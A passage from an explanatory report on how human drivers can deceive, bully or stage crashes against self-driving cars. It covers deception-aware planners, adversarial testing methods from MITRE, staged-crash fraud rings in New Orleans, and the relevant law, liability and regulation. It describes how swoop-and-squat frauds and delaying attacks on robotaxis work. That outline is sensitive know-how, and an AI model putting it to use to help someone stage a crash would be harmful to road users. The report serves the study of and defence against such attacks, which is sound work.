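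Hiding the self-driving technology is easy on a Tesla but impractical on a Waymo, which has conspicuous sensors. Another drawback is that police officers and pedestrians would find it harder to tell whether anyone is driving.

### Allowing for deception

Other road users can still mislead an unmarked self-driving car with a feint. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a planner that guards against such deception. It estimates the probability that a road user is of each possible kind, such as a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider, and prepares for the worst move by any kind whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

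The car also accounts for how the other person's next moves would change those probabilities, so it can prepare for someone who acts like a pedestrian to surprise it later. It can also test the person. In one simulated run, the person switched between the two kinds of movement to stay ambiguous. The car turned left, and the person's reaction showed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian couldn't move fast enough to block it, the car then turned right and passed safely.

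The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated crossings for each combination of planner and opponent. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. The last column uses the same runs as the first column of figures, but also counts those in which the car took more than 10 seconds.

| Planner | Failures, deceiver within the planner's assumptions | Failures, deceiver outside them | Failures, person not trying to deceive | Car didn't finish |
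|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its best guess | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% | 40.7% |
| Prepares for all but unlikely kinds | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6% | 39.5% |
| Prepares for every kind at all times | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 84.6% |
| Deception Game | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% | 5.9% |

The planner from Hu and colleagues failed less often and completed more crossings than the others as long as the deceiver acted within the planner's assumptions. But its failure rate rose sixfold when the deceiver made moves it had ruled out as too unlikely. Lowering the likelihood threshold would rule out fewer moves, but would make the planner more like the one that prepares for everything. That planner didn't finish most crossings, even when people weren't trying to deceive it (54.5% unfinished).

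The planner doesn't have to decide whether someone is malicious, so it avoids the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues' detector of suspicious paths produced. However, the tests were small. Apart from some preliminary work, they involved one other road user at a time, and the test with a modern trajectory predictor used only one intersection. Nobody has shown that the method works in a commercial car.

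### When stopping is what the attacker wants

A car that can't tell what another driver is doing could stop safely and ask for help. This works well against someone who wants to cause a crash, provided that nobody runs into the stopped car, but it causes the very delay that another driver might want.

The length of the stop therefore matters as much as the decision to stop. In the first cut-in example, the self-driving car lost 1.4 seconds. If the same car stopped and waited five minutes for remote help, it would lose more than 200 times as much time. An attacker who wants to delay the car achieves less if it instead slows down, pulls over briefly or takes another street.

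Remote staff can help with some of these problems. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo, an employee spoke to them through the car. Staff could also confirm that a road is clear or tell the car to turn round, but they can't move a driver who is deliberately blocking the car.

Help can also be slow. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection and finally called the police. This may be the same 50-minute wait mentioned earlier, and nothing suggests that an attacker caused it. But it shows that a single stop can last a long time and trap people who have nothing to do with the car.

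Several attackers could also overload the remote staff. Suppose five people are on duty and each needs three minutes to free a car. One stuck car waits three minutes, but if 20 get stuck at once, the last five wait 12 minutes. A company could hire more staff or design the cars to resolve more situations without help. The second option brings back the original problem of deciding when it is safe to keep going.

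### Measuring how hard a car is to exploit

Makers need a way to compare how well these defences work against someone who is trying to beat them. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022), Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, argue that testers should judge a defence by how hard it is for an attacker to find something that defeats it.

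An average safety score can't measure this, because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a manoeuvre makes a car fail half the time but comes up by chance only once in a million encounters. It adds one failure per two million encounters to the car's record, which nobody would notice. But an attacker who discovers the manoeuvre can repeat it whenever they like and succeed half the time. Waymo's 91% figure is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but it is little evidence about whether a car has such a weakness.

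A fixed set of tests has a similar flaw. Two protections may do equally well on it even though an attacker could easily find new ways around one of them. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore make the tester search for a weakness in each protection separately. The tester has to state in advance:

- what the attacker knows and can do
- how the protection works
- what behaviour the car must preserve.

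A search program then tries attacks in simulation, scores each one and uses the scores to choose the next one. If none succeeds, the number of attempts gives some idea of how hard the protection is to defeat.

Attacks also score points for partial success. An attack scores highest if the car behaves unsafely and raises no alarm, and lower if the alarm comes too late to brake safely. It still scores some points if it only makes the car hand control to its driver unnecessarily. The equivalent for a robotaxi would be a needless stop, so this kind of scoring would count attacks that only delay the car.

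The team demonstrated the method on altered stop signs, which is tampering rather than manipulation by driving. The protection checked two image detectors against each other and against a map of where stop signs should be. After 150 rounds of searching, the program hadn't found an attack that defeated it. Each simulation took about an hour. In a car park test with a real vehicle, three of the altered signs ranked in the same order as in simulation.

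A failed search doesn't prove safety. If the 150 attempts had been random, a success rate of up to 2% would still be plausible, and at 2% an attacker would need about 50 attempts on average to succeed. The search wasn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide. A better search program might also succeed where this one failed, and the detectors in the demonstration are now old.

A collision score can hide behavior that other drivers could exploit. In an October 2026 driving test reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an automated driving system passed the simulated cut-in tests without a collision but overreacted in 81% of cases. An aggressive driver could take advantage of that overreaction. The same system collided in 56% of tests with a left-turning vehicle, so its caution in one situation didn't carry over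 to another. These were standard tests, and an attacker would look for situations they don't cover in which the system does worse.

Targeted fixes can also fall short when nobody is attacking. After its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. It also tested the cars with the school district's buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that another violation followed in January, bringing the total to 24.

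A test for bullying based on MITRE's approach could give human drivers a fixed number of attempts against a self-driving car on a closed track and pay them for every second they gain. The tester would record how many attempts they needed to find a reliable trick and how much time it saved them. After each software change, the drivers would start again and look for new tricks. Similarly, in adversarial training against pairs of cars, a planner that has learned to resist one set of attackers should then face attackers trained to beat the new version.

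## What can law and recorded evidence deter?

People manipulated other drivers into crashes long before self-driving cars existed, and prosecutors have learned how to catch them. In a swoop-and-squat fraud, the driver of the "squat" car pulls in front of the victim. A partner in the "swoop" car then cuts in front of the squat car, whose driver brakes hard, and the victim hits the squat car from behind. The swoop car races off, and the people in the squat car claim for injuries. NICB's *Staged Auto Accident Fraud*, a guide from an American insurance-crime organisation, describes a freeway version in which a third criminal boxes the victim in to prevent a lane change.

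The California Department of Insurance's *Automobile Collision* lists a fraud scheme in which a driver appears to give way at an intersection, lets a collision happen and later denies having offered to.

A self-driving car would be a poor target for swoop-and-squat. The motoring organisation AAA advises drivers to leave more space ahead so they have room to stop, and self-driving cars tend to do this anyway. They may also react faster. If a self-driving car at 25 m/s takes half a second to react, it travels 12.5 m before braking, so it can stop behind a squat car that was 20 m ahead and braked equally hard. The fraudster would have to cut in much closer, and a recording of that would make the crash look like the fraudster's fault.

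### How investigators caught the New Orleans ring

A New Orleans ring used a cruder method, in which drivers called slammers deliberately hit 18-wheeler trucks with cars full of passengers, who then blamed the truck driver. *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys in Staged Collision* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Louisiana, 2026) describes how lawyers paid the slammers and sued on the passengers' behalf, while "spotters" drove the slammers away. Prosecutors say the scheme ran from about December 2011 to December 2024, and they have charged 63 people. In March 2026 a jury convicted two lawyers and their firms of fraud, obstruction of justice and witness tampering. According to *Sentencing delayed for attorneys in staged crash scheme* (Dickerson, 2026), the court later postponed their sentencing.

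Another lawyer, Danny Keating, bought crashes in advance. *Staging 31 Big Rig Crashes Sends Man To Prison* (Rivers, 2026) reports that he paid a slammer, Damian Labeaud, $1,000 per passenger for crashes with trucks and $500 for others. The case covered 31 crashes and 77 plaintiffs. In October 2026 a judge sentenced Keating to 32 months in prison.

A single staged crash could look ordinary even to the police. *This scam costs La. drivers millions every year* (Perlstein, 2019) describes one from 6 June 2017. Labeaud returned to the scene posing as a witness, brought the police officer a bottle of water and blamed the truck driver. The officer also concluded that the truck driver was at fault. Six days later, the ring hit a truck that had a video camera. The plaintiffs dropped their lawsuit when the trucking company's lawyer revealed the recording.

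Lawyers for the two trucking companies then compared the crashes and found Labeaud, Keating and the same silver pickup in both. Phone records showed calls between Labeaud and Keating shortly before the first collision, and a voice expert identified Labeaud's voice in the officer's body camera footage. Defence lawyers looked for recurring names in more than 20 other suspicious lawsuits. Labeaud and Keating eventually pleaded guilty and cooperated with investigators, according to FreightWaves' *Louisiana staged truck accident scheme*.

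Crash statistics supported the same conclusion. Boing Boing's *1 in 750 trillion*, summarising a New Yorker article, says that sideswipes involving 18-wheelers on one 14-mile stretch of motorway rose from 69 a year in 2004 to nearly 200 in 2017. The average number of people in the cars rose from 1.4 to more than 3.

A single camera exposed one fraud, but investigators had to compare many crashes to find the ring. A robotaxi company could compare crashes more easily because it holds the recordings from its whole fleet.

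### Which offences already apply?

British law already covers most interference with self-driving cars, according to the Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). Obstructing the highway is a crime. Cutting in front of a self-driving car counts as driving without reasonable consideration for others, even if it isn't dangerous. But that offence applies only if the driving inconveniences another person, so someone who cuts in front of an empty robotaxi with nobody behind it might not commit it.

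In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 creates a more serious offence for people who intentionally interfere with a vehicle, or put something on a road, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to interfere, but not that they meant to hurt anyone. Because the court also considers what the person knew, a driver who had learned that a harmless-looking drift makes a certain car swerve could be guilty where a driver who did not know this would not be. But the Commissions' examples involve blocking sensors or shining lasers at them, so it is less certain that a court would treat a cut-in as interference.

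Scotland relies on the older offence of culpable and reckless conduct. In a 1983 case, a farmer burned a field and smoke drifted onto the road. One vehicle stopped and another ran into it. The court convicted the farmer, who had touched neither vehicle and had a legitimate reason for the fire. A driver who tricks a self-driving car into stopping in front of traffic might face the same charge.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a British offence of causing danger on the road that results in a self-driving car killing or seriously injuring someone. It also extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover driving software and equipment. This extension took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The tampering offence would apply to a hacker but probably not to a driver who only cuts in. Under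 section 47 of the Act, the person in the driver's seat generally does not commit an offence through the way the car drives itself.

Prosecutors in Arizona and California have used general offences. The Arizona case is the closest to a driver using his own car to attack a self-driving one. In early 2020, police in Tempe arrested a former Waymo vehicle operator who had pulled in front of Waymo cars and braked hard until one hit him. KGUN 9's *Man accused of intentionally causing Waymo vehicle to crash into his car* lists the charges as aggravated assault, criminal damage, endangerment and reckless driving. A person was driving the Waymo, so the crash isn't evidence of how the software would respond. But the charges were for what the man did, so prosecutors could bring the same ones if software were driving.

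*LA driver arrested for auto insurance fraud after intentional collision* (2022), from the law-enforcement union CSLEA, describes the arrest of a California pickup driver accused of causing a freeway collision with another human driver for an insurance payout. The charges included fraud and assault with a deadly weapon. Because prosecutors can treat a car as a weapon, staging a crash is much riskier for the attacker than only filing a false claim.

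Coalitions also risk conspiracy charges, because agreeing to commit a crime can itself be an offence. *Operation Sideswipe Spotter Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Stage Automobile Accidents*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Louisiana, describes a man who followed Labeaud in a separate car and picked him up after two crashes. The man hit nobody, but a judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and ordered him to pay the victims $71,816. A driver who lawfully blocks a lane while a partner forces a crash could also be charged with conspiracy.

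### When every movement looks ordinary

Prosecutors would have to show that such a driver's blocking was part of a plan, because hard braking, drifting and driving slowly all have innocent explanations. Acero's simulated attacks stayed within basic traffic laws, so a court would have to infer intent from something other than a traffic violation.

The evidence in Tempe was unusually good. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo*, video from two Waymo cars showed the man moving in front of them and braking to a stop. The Daily Beast viewed footage of him braking on open roads far from any traffic light. He admitted "brake-checking" the car, and passengers had watched him do it.

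Without an admission, repetition may be the best evidence. Suppose ordinary drivers brake hard in front of a robotaxi in one encounter in 1,000, and a million drivers each meet the fleet 50 times a year. The expected number of incidents per driver is 0.05. If incidents are independent,

$$P(\text{2 or more}) = 1-e^{-0.05}(1+0.05) \approx 0.0012$$

Among a million innocent drivers, about 1,200 would have two or more incidents in a year by chance, so two incidents are weak evidence of an attack. Each driver's chance of having five or more is about 2.5 in a billion, so even one such driver in the million would be unlikely. However, some people brake hard more often than others, so a pattern of incidents can identify a driver worth investigating but can't distinguish a habitually bad driver from an attacker. Messages, payments or calls between several drivers would be much stronger evidence.

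The difficulty in deterring everyday bullying is enforcement. Suppose pushing in saves a driver 10 seconds, worth 5 cents at $18 an hour, and the fine is $200. A driver who cared only about money would stop if the chance of a fine exceeded one in 4,000. If drivers bullied Waymo cars on one trip in 50, there would be about 10,000 incidents a week, and two or three fines a week would in theory be enough to deter them. In practice, hardly anyone would hear about so few fines, and police have little reason to pursue a 10-second delay.

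### Who pays for the damage?

If an attack causes a crash, an injured person needs compensation whether or not anyone finds the attacker. British law makes the self-driving car's insurer pay first for an accident the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who is liable, such as another driver or the manufacturer.

Suppose a feint makes a self-driving car brake hard, a van hits it from behind and a passenger in the car suffers £100,000 of harm. The car's insurer pays the passenger. A court might hold the feinting driver 70% responsible, the van driver 20% and the manufacturer 10%. If nobody can identify the feinting driver, the insurer can claim only against the other two, and both will blame that driver.

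The law might not treat the self-driving car as the cause of such a crash. The Law Commissions considered a case in which a car stops unexpectedly and two vehicles behind it collide, and found disagreement over whether the stopped car had caused the collision. They recommended leaving such questions to the courts until there were real cases to learn from, and 38 of the 58 people and organisations that responded agreed.

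The manufacturer's share would probably depend on how reasonable the car's reaction was. A careful human driver also brakes when someone cuts in. Driving into a stopped police car, as Autoware did in the Acero tests, is harder to excuse. But the insurer would have to prove a defect, which is difficult when the software is opaque, and British product liability law may not cover over-the-air updates.

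Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect from the scientific knowledge available when they released the product. Published attacks could weaken that defence for later products with the same flaw.

A court can reduce an injured attacker's compensation to reflect their share of the fault. The insurance scheme covers death, injury and most property damage, but not purely financial loss, such as lost income from a delay. A company whose car was held up for an hour by a blockade would have to sue the blockers itself.

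In 2024, Waymo sued two San Francisco Bay Area residents for a total of about $271,000 over damage to its cars, The Independent reports. One, a Tesla driver, had allegedly rammed a robotaxi from behind on purpose. He blamed the robotaxi in a social media post quoted in Futurism's *Waymo suing vandals destroying robotaxis*. A recording is particularly useful in a dispute like this because the robotaxi has no driver to testify.

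### What the cameras can prove

Video can show how the other car moved, and the self-driving car's logs can show what its software detected, predicted and decided. Together they could help a court tell a deliberate feint from a software error. The British insurance scheme will depend heavily on such data, and the Law Commissions considered whether companies should have to share it with insurers.

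So far, robotaxi video has mostly helped in simpler cases, such as two against people on foot. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2024) charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars, whose cameras had recorded every incident. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2025) also charged a man accused of diving onto a Waymo's bonnet and putting a traffic cone over its sensors.

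Police have also used Waymo video to pursue drivers. ABC15's *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases* quotes a police sergeant in Mesa, Arizona, as saying that the footage helped convict a road-rage suspect, though a person was driving that Waymo too. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police published footage from a driverless Waymo to find a hit-and-run driver. None of these cases is known to have ended in a conviction for manipulating a car that was driving itself.

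Recordings can also fail to identify anyone. EV Wire describes a burglary in San Francisco in which the suspect used a Waymo as a getaway car. The account that booked the ride did not lead police to the suspect, and the video was no help by the time they sought a warrant. An attacker with a stolen car or false number plates could avoid identification in much the same way.

Cameras meant for driving also record everyone nearby, which raises privacy objections. Michigan Public (2026) reports that critics of the Los Angeles investigation accused the authorities of using Waymo's cars as a mobile surveillance platform. WHYY's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* quotes a warning against "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data".

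Saving a short clip after a crash raises less of a privacy objection than keeping long-term records. A company would need to keep number plates and locations for weeks or months to notice that the same two cars keep turning up together around stuck robotaxis, and nearly all of those records would concern innocent people. A compromise would be to keep detailed records only of crashes and unexplained stops, and to require a warrant before police could search them. This would catch repeated blockades but miss attackers whose practice runs had no visible effect.

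### Must companies test against hostile drivers?

Catching attackers afterwards would matter less if regulators made companies look for these weaknesses first. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor the cars after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

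Neither the summary nor Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions tests in which drivers try to make the car fail. The latter says manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. That general duty could cover hostile driving, but it would leave much to the judgment of the manufacturer and whoever reviews the safety case.

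The UN's legal instruments also take effect at different times. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the expected start date for the rules. But a United Nations notice (2026) shows that draft Regulation 185, on approving vehicles, was open to objections for six months from then, so countries that use it can't rely on it before early 2027. ERTICO lists the United States among the framework's supporters, but that support doesn't by itself bind American carmakers.

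UN cybersecurity rules are a poor fit for dealing with hostile drivers, because they concern threats to a vehicle's electronics. In the United States, the clearest regulatory action has come after incidents, through recalls and permit restrictions such as California's freeway ban. The conditions for lifting that ban don't mention hostile drivers.

As of late 2026, there is no clear sign of an explicit duty to test self-driving cars against hostile driving, so searches for weaknesses, such as the one MITRE proposed, appear to be voluntary.
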